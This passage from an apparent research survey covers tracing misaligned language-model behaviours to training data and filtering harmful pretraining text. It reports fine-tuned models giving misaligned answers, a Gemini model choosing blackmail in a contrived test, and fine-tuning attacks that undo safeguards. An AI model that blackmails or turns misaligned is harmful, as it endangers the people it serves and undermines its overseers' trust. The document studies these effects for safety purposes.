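To reduce the compute needed for repeated training, the researchers shortened the fine-tuning. They took the 7-billion-parameter model from the end of mid-training and trained a small set of added parameters on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the original data. They scored the examples with four methods: EK-FAC, a comparison of activations, a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's activations), and a language model that judged each text. After deleting the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, they trained again and asked 100 questions about each behaviour.

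Refusal was the only behaviour that fell clearly further after deleting the traced examples than after random deletion. The most surprising failure was with telling users that their feelings are valid. Only 50 examples, about 0.2%, contained such a phrase, but deleting 2,500 examples did not make the model say it any less. This may be partly because the judge was instructed to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, which could have led it to miss some of the plainest examples.

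Deleting the examples chosen by the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had hardly learned to act as an assistant and scored low on all the other behaviours too. A retraining test therefore needs a measure of general ability to distinguish a successful deletion from a failed training run.

In another experiment, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on only coding problems, or only reasoning and science problems. Nearly all the habits appeared anyway, including presenting both sides and leaning liberal. Bold type and comments that feelings are valid were less common, and refusal did not increase. When the researchers added the examples most associated with refusal to the coding data, the model began to refuse. This is good evidence that those examples teach refusal, since deleting them weakened the behaviour and adding them produced it. Refusal,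 which most developers want to keep, was the only behaviour the researchers could delete.

They also removed the bold markers from the training text without deleting any documents. The share of answers containing bold type did not fall.

These tests could have missed small effects. If each of the 100 answers either shows a habit or does not, and about half do, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A 5-point drop, like the one Paulo and colleagues found, could not be distinguished from chance. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both, deleting the most influential quarter or fifth of the data did not eliminate any behaviour, except perhaps refusal, but the repeated runs in the first study made a modest effect measurable.

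### A check with a known source

The failures would mean little if the scoring methods did not work at all, so Rosser and Lee tested the methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning a model on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the harmless half alone did not. They then used each method to choose half of the mixture to delete.

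| How they chose the 6,000 deleted examples | Bad advice deleted | Harmless conversations deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

Deleting documents by EK-FAC score lowered misalignment by 6.5 points, but deleting random documents lowered it by 4.8, so the scores account for only 1.7 points of the drop. The judge and the probe clearly worked, so the simplest explanation of the earlier failures, that every method was broken, is wrong. However, a method that can find bad financial advice might still be poor at finding the sources of a liberal lean.

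Deleting more of the bad advice did not always reduce misalignment more. EK-FAC removed 191 more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that bad examples differ in their effect, though here the activation method seems to have found the more important ones. How the query is built may also matter, since Paulo and colleagues contrasted aligned and misaligned answers to the same question.

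The harmless conversations probably counteracted some of the bad advice. After deletion with the probe, 1,417 bad examples remained, almost five times the 295 that were enough in the career experiment, yet only 2.7% of answers were misaligned. This comparison is rough because the models, data and tests all differed, but Kowal and colleagues also found that the good half of a mixed dataset suppressed the trait. Deletion should therefore work better when the remaining data teaches the opposite behaviour than when it teaches the same behaviour.

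### Taught by a few documents, taught by many, or only elicited

There are three main explanations for a behaviour that appears during fine-tuning, and they predict different results:

| Explanation | After deleting the highest-scoring examples | After training only on unrelated examples | Before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few documents teach it | Falls more than after random deletion | Absent | Absent |
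| Many documents each teach a little of it | Falls about as much as after random deletion | Present if those examples also teach it | Absent |
| The model already has it, and fine-tuning elicits it | Falls about as much as after random deletion | Present | Present after a suitable prompt |

Refusal fits the first explanation best. Most of the other habits seem to fit the third, because Rosser and Lee found signs of them before fine-tuning. Only 14.5% of the mid-trained model's answers were usable as an assistant's, compared with 49% after the short fine-tuning and 98% for the published model. When the researchers started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some habits the difference disappeared.

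They also took answers from the published model, cut them off just before a habit appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue. For most habits, it continued the same way. Refusal and validating feelings were the exceptions, so fine-tuning probably teaches both, but deletion removed only refusal. Validating feelings may come from a general warmth spread over many examples, which would fit the second explanation.

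An elicited habit may come from an earlier stage of training. Olmo 3's mid-training data already included Tulu 3, an older collection of example conversations that overlaps with the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee repeated two of the deletion tests on the version of the model from before mid-training. That version needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. Deletion worked somewhat better on it, especially for the habit of validating feelings, as one would expect if mid-training had supplied part of the habit.

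It is less clear whether fine-tuning teaches emergent misalignment or elicits it. OpenAI's "toxic persona" experiments suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a type of character already learned in pretraining. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against a general evil persona. If fine-tuning switched one on, the model should misbehave about equally on all kinds of prompt. They ran 822 prompts through models before fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the fine-tuning data. Closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation between distance and maliciousness that averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

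Instructing a model to be evil produced no such pattern on average, with a correlation of −0.08, but the correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models. Li and colleagues also rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. The misalignment rate was about half as high for the code versions as for the advice versions.

These results show that the effect depends on the training data, but they don't rule out elicitation, because a familiar setting could bring out a character more strongly. The correlation of −0.73 also comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result. Still, if deleting documents mainly changes behaviour on prompts similar to them, a retraining test that uses only dissimilar prompts could miss the change.

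The second explanation is plausible partly because harmful training effects need not be visible in any single document. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful. As the answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. They also taught models false versions of 12 facts in two ways. Content filters flagged almost none of this data, and persona vectors could not distinguish the two ways of teaching a fact, although one caused more misalignment in 11 of the 12 cases. The study did not test influence functions, which might have done better.

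Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a model can still acquire a preference from fine-tuning data after filters have removed the samples that seem to carry it. Readers of Rosser and Lee's post disagreed with its authors about why. One reader suspected that the remaining text strengthens a whole persona that happens to have the preference, while one of the authors thought it more likely that every sample leans very slightly towards the preference, in a way an expert on the subject might notice. The first explanation resembles elicitation, the second resembles teaching by many documents, and no experiment has yet distinguished between them.

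### When deletion fails but the documents still matter

Tracing may be correct even if deleting the traced documents doesn't remove the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT means supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers) compares deleting examples with replacing their answers. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data. When another Gemini model had written the answers, the fine-tuned model sometimes chose blackmail in a contrived test, and it doubted that the year was really 2026. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the researchers used Ai2's original answers instead.

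The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For 734 prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using the Gemini answers for only these prompts was enough to cause the doubts about the year, and using the original answers for only these prompts was enough to prevent them. But dropping the prompts from the Gemini version had almost no effect. The results were the same for blackmail when the researchers tested 540 prompts that involved role-play.

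The documents can therefore cause the behaviour without being necessary for it. Replacement answers teach the model to behave differently, but after a deletion nothing in the data does, and the remaining Gemini answers still lead it towards the same behaviour. Google DeepMind argues that deletion is a natural test when a behaviour depends on a few examples, but a poor one when any large enough subset would produce it. Blackmail seems to be the second kind of behaviour, because even the Gemini answers to 89 prompts, under 1% of the data, increased it.

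Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found a similar contrast with influence functions. They studied how often four models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen this behaviour and the 2.5% that should most weaken it. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting them so that the assistant declined to answer had a strong effect, larger than that of rewriting random examples. Every run used the same data order, so reshuffling can't explain the difference.

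This shows that the scores found examples with unusual power to change the model but, as with IF-Guide's penalty, not that the original text had taught the behaviour. Luo and colleagues make a similar distinction and report the same contrast for refusing unsafe requests, where Rosser and Lee had some success with deletion. One study removed 2.5% of the data and the other removed 10% to 25%. For refusal, the probe and the language model judge worked better than EK-FAC.

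### A disputed replication and the limits of the negative result

The result for bold type may not be reliable. In a quick, informal replication done with an AI model's help, one reader found that removing bold markers from the right documents did reduce bold answers. According to this reader, the original experiment had removed them only from the coding data. The original experiment also measured bold type in 29% of answers before fine-tuning and 96% after it, but the reader found it in 69% before fine-tuning when the prompts used the standard chat format. The reader's test questions may have differed from the original ones. If the 69% figure is right, though, the habit was mostly in place before fine-tuning, which would support elicitation but leave less for any deletion to remove.

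Another objection was that the post's title, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, doesn't specify a stage of training. One of the authors agreed that the work isn't relevant to pretraining. That limits what the work implies about tracing, because many harmful habits may begin during pretraining. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour seems to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together rather than from reinforcement learning.

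The evidence from pretraining is somewhat more favourable to removal. In the IF-Guide experiments, ignoring the chosen 2% of tokens during training made the model about half as toxic, although deleting whole documents had little effect. That model started from random parameters, so it had no previously learned behaviour for the remaining text to elicit. When the same kind of text is deleted from a fine-tuning file, the model may already have been trained on thousands of similar passages.

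## Filtering, rewriting and counterbalancing the documents found

A developer who has traced a behaviour to a set of documents can delete them, hide single tokens from training, rewrite passages, tag them, or keep everything and add text that teaches the opposite. In the Gemini experiments, writing new answers to the traced prompts changed the model's behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not.

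### What the model still learns after each change

Suppose that in a forum thread about a fence, one neighbour writes "I know what time you leave for work" and the other sends a frightened reply.

| Change | What the model still learns from the thread |
|---|---|
| Delete the thread | Nothing, not even its ordinary English |
| Mask the threat, so that the model reads it but training ignores its prediction | The quarrel, and how people reply to a threat |
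| Replace the threat with placeholder tokens | The quarrel and the reply, with a hole between them |
| Rewrite the thread as an article about harassment | That such threats exist and why they are harmful |
| Mark the threat with a tag | How to threaten, and that the tag goes with threats |
| Add threads in which neighbours calm down | How to threaten, and another way for a quarrel to end |

Masking leaves the threat's tokens out of the loss, as IF-Guide does with λ = 0. The model is no longer trained to predict the threat, but the threat remains in the context when the model predicts the reply, so training continues to shape how the model represents it. Replacing the threat with placeholder tokens prevents this but leaves sentences incomplete. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning took about four times as many tokens after replacement as after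 masking.

The effect of deleting documents depends partly on what replaces them. If the developer replaces deleted quarrels with random web pages, some of those pages will also be quarrels. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes a milder approach, in which a doubtful document appears in training less often instead of being removed. This might suit a chemistry text that is useful to both students and poisoners, but Young offers no experiments. IF-Guide's penalty is harsher than deletion because it trains the model to make the chosen tokens less likely.

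### Removing knowledge of weapons and medicine

The most convincing results come from removing knowledge. The researchers chose the text with classifiers that recognise a subject, and traced nothing.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some by answering harmless and harmful science questions, and used these to compare six classifiers. One resembled CoLoR-Filter with harmful text as the target. It flagged a document if a model specialised in weapons text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. Two others did better:

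- Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier finds.
- A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94, and the researchers used it because running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much.

They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each. On four-option questions from WMDP, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the fall relative to chance was

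(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

The filtered model showed no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, prose and code. But the unfiltered model answered only a third of the questions correctly, so the result is weak evidence about models that know the subject well.

Adding Sonnet as a second check made the filter worse. A model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, even though Sonnet had been the best classifier on the test documents. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from model-written documents. Judging a filter therefore requires retraining a model on the filtered data, not just measuring the classifier's accuracy on a test set.

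O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, studied whether filtering can protect models whose weights anyone can download and modify. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon:

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program looked for these terms in every training document and approved those with fewer than two, about 92% of the pretraining corpus.
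3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The strong filter skipped the third step and removed every document with at least two terms, which were 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the mid-training documents. The weak filter used the classifier on the mid-training data and removed 5.0% of it, so the classifier kept nearly half of the documents the word list had flagged. Running the classifier took about 0.8% of the compute used for training.

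The filtered models did no better than chance on the hazardous questions when they had to recognise the right answer without seeing lettered options. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations when a forbidden subject comes up, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

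Filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. An agent with a search engine would often have access to such text. Circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. The researchers concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since WMDP and its training documents cost over $200,000 to make.

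Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens in the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could match the loss of their largest token-filtered model on medical papers with 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

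When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then needs more training to recover its other abilities.

*DETER* describes a way to use the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step raises the model's loss on medical text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the loss down to that of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

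Both numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance attack. The difference is probably mostly due to the measures used, although the subjects and models differ too. A model's loss on medical papers can fall as soon as it learns their style and vocabulary, but it needs facts to answer questions about hazardous biology. Claims about how hard a filter is to undo therefore depend on how recovery is measured.

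### Rewriting, refusals and tags in Safety Pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined several changes to the training data of models with 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers gave each web page a harm score from 0 to 5. The researchers kept the pages that scored 0 and had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 as podcasts, classroom lectures and other forms. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those conversations into "moral education" articles about the ethics involved.

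One of the rewritten pages was a photo caption about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains racism. This gives the model the moral context that the caption lacked. However, the printed part of the conversation mentions neither Duluth nor the year, so rewriting can lose facts it is supposed to preserve.

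For the last change, the researchers inserted a special token, or tag, at random positions in harmful passages, making up about 5% of their length. When the trained model generates text, the software keeps several candidate continuations and checks how likely the tag is to follow each one. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities and chooses the most likely continuation from the rest.

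All the models then had the same assistant training, including examples of refusals, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests afterwards:

| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 23.0% |
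| All the changes, with tags and tag-avoiding software | 8.4% |

Nearly half of the total improvement came from the last row, where the model still learns from the harmful text but the software steers it away. Chen and colleagues object that a jailbreak could bring out knowledge learned this way. Someone with the weights could also generate text without the software. Adding tags only during assistant training left attack success at about 30%, so they needed to be there from the start.

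Before the mathematics training, attack success was 1.6% for the standard model and 0.7% for the model with everything except the tags. The main benefit was therefore that safe behaviour survived later training better. Attack success for the second model still rose from 0.7% to 23.0%, which is a large increase, although Maini and colleagues call the increase for their models marginal.

The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% after training on only the safest pages suggests that a model needs some exposure to harmful subjects. Maini and colleagues draw this conclusion without including a model trained on an equally small random selection of pages. The safest pages are also a narrower sample of the web, which might have weakened the model in other ways.

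### Why subject classifiers work better on abilities than on tendencies

If a rare technique appears in only 40 documents, using a classifier that catches 95% of them to filter them out leaves two, which may be too few for a model to learn from. If 40 million documents contain threats, a classifier that catches the same share leaves two million. Even without those, a model could produce a threat from what it learned from ordinary dialogue.

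O'Brien and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their filter succeeded where filters for toxic text had disappointing results. They suspect that seeing bad examples helps a model avoid bad behaviour, but that this doesn't apply to facts. When they attacked versions of the Safety Pretraining model with fine-tuning, the filtered versions did not consistently resist better than the unfiltered ones.

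In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained on filtered images produced more unsafe images after fine-tuning, even when all the fine-tuning images were safe. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* showed no similar effect after harmless fine-tuning.

Filtering documents by subject can also fail to keep knowledge out of a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from the existing studies that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for narrower scientific topics. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Computer security is especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

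Filtering can still reduce harmful tendencies. A simple toxicity filter made Pythia-160M less toxic in the IF-Guide experiments, and filtering out text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' models. But filtering has not reliably kept such tendencies low under attack or after further training.

### How many harmless tokens a filter removes

Suppose 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is harmful and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens. The corpus has 1 billion harmful tokens and 999 billion harmless ones, so the classifier flags about 10 billion harmless tokens. Even if it also flags every harmful token, it flags about ten harmless tokens for each harmful one.

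Screening documents with a word list before running the classifier can reduce the problem. Suppose the list selects 95% of the harmful tokens and 5% of the harmless ones, and the classifier flags 90% of the harmful text it receives. Harmless pages that contain the listed words are harder to classify, so the false positive rate on them might be 2% instead of 1%.

| Filter | Tokens the classifier reads | Harmful tokens removed | Harmless tokens removed |
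|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1,000 billion | 0.90 billion | 10 billion |
| Word list, then classifier | 51 billion | 0.86 billion | 1 billion |

The two-step filter misses slightly more harmful text but removes a tenth as much harmless text. Running a 400-million-parameter classifier on the whole corpus would take about 2% of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on it. Running the classifier only on text the list flagged, as the two-step filter does, would take about 0.1%.

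Losing 10 billion harmless tokens out of a trillion hardly matters if they are a random sample. If they all come from a subject that makes up 2% of the corpus, the model loses half of the text on that subject.

### When tracing would be worth its cost

Scoring a whole corpus with a model's own gradients takes about as much compute as training the model. Matlin and colleagues argue that tracing can still be worthwhile if it leads to a reusable rule. A ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it, but if the high-ranking documents share a property that explains their influence, a developer can train a lightweight classifier to recognise it in any corpus. For example, tracing might reveal that a model learns to threaten people mainly from threads in which someone posts an address before the first insult, a pattern developers would not have thought to filter for.

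Matlin and colleagues don't report any new experiments. They propose a comparison:

1. Train a model of 410 million or 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, save ten checkpoints, and score the training text with TRAK or EK-FAC.
2. Compare the highest- and lowest-scoring text, test possible explanations with small changes to the data, and turn the surviving one into a filter that needs no gradients. Limit human inspection to about eight hours.
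3. Use the filter to choose 10 billion tokens from a separate corpus of 20 billion, and train a new 1-billion-parameter model on them.
4. Do the same with cheaper ways of choosing text, such as perplexity, quality classifiers and similarity of embeddings. Let each of them spend the compute that tracing used on extra training or on trying other mixtures.
5. Train at least three models for each method, and test them on tasks that played no part in the tracing.

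The traced rule succeeds if it beats the best alternative by a statistically significant margin, lowers scores on other abilities by no more than half a percentage point, and raises perplexity by no more than 1%. If it fails on two different target behaviours, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted at that scale.

This is a demanding test. Training the new model takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the first model also has 1 billion parameters and the developer computes gradients for all its text at all ten checkpoints, tracing takes about 6 × 10²⁰. The less compute-intensive methods could then use nearly eleven times as much compute on selection and training as the traced rule uses to train its one new model. Counting all the tracing compute against a single run is also somewhat unfair to the traced rule, because its main advantage is that developers can reuse it. Spread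 over a hundred runs of this size, tracing would add only a tenth to the compute for each.

The evidence is mixed on whether tracing can produce a reusable rule for new text. In the arithmetic experiments, the same formats of text were influential in different runs even though the individual passages changed, and a reusable rule requires this kind of consistency. But the properties that Paulo and colleagues could name in influential career advice, such as overconfidence, explained only part of its effect. In Rosser and Lee's financial advice experiment, a language model that simply read the examples beat every tracing method. IF-Guide hasn't been tested this way because nobody has turned its selections into a rule for new text.

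Another advantage of classifiers is that developers can share them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this for material such as bioweapon protocols, since no developer benefits from having it in a corpus. Developers could also share a rule derived from a list of traced documents, even though the list itself is of little use to a developer with a different corpus.

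### Side effects

Filters remove a larger share of the harmless text about some groups of people than about others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people that were removed. A widely used list of mostly sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Two filters for general quality removed far more text and had the opposite gender bias. The harsher one removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women.

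In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The same word list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The comparison left out sentences that no filter had flagged, so these figures don't show what share of all text about either group a filter would remove. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. This figure doesn't apply to flagged text in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

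Filters can also remove text by minorities. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that the word list used for the C4 corpus removes a disproportionate amount of African American English. Tracing might not avoid this problem, since a document can get a high influence score for containing the same insults as the harmful output, even if its writer was quoting them or using them among friends.

Outsiders can rarely check for such losses. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the weapons-biology work, points out that developers who report filtering for safety don't describe their methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a recent example, mentions filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

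Filtering may also make a model worse at recognising harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite work by Longpre and colleagues, who found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at classifying toxicity. Rathi and Radford found that this need not happen when a filter removes a whole subject. They trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model trained with placeholder tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more of the other questions. They attribute this to the model only having to detect words it had never learned to use. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse one and discuss the other.

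This matters for Young's main proposal, which is to train a model on a filtered corpus, use it to filter the corpus again, and repeat. If each round removes a share p of the remaining harmful text, (1 − p)ⁿ of the original amount is left after n rounds. With p = 0.5, three rounds leave an eighth. But the harmful text left after the first round is what the filter missed, so a second round helps only if the new model classifies it differently. Young argues that a model trained on clean text might detect harmful text because it looks unusual, but admits that the model might also fail to recognise such text.

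Young also notes that documents that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. A chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a guide to logistics could each pass a filter but together help someone make a weapon. Methods that judge one document at a time will miss this danger, whether they use a classifier or an influence score.

Finally, Matlin and colleagues warn that knowing which sources shape a behaviour could help people who want to poison training data.
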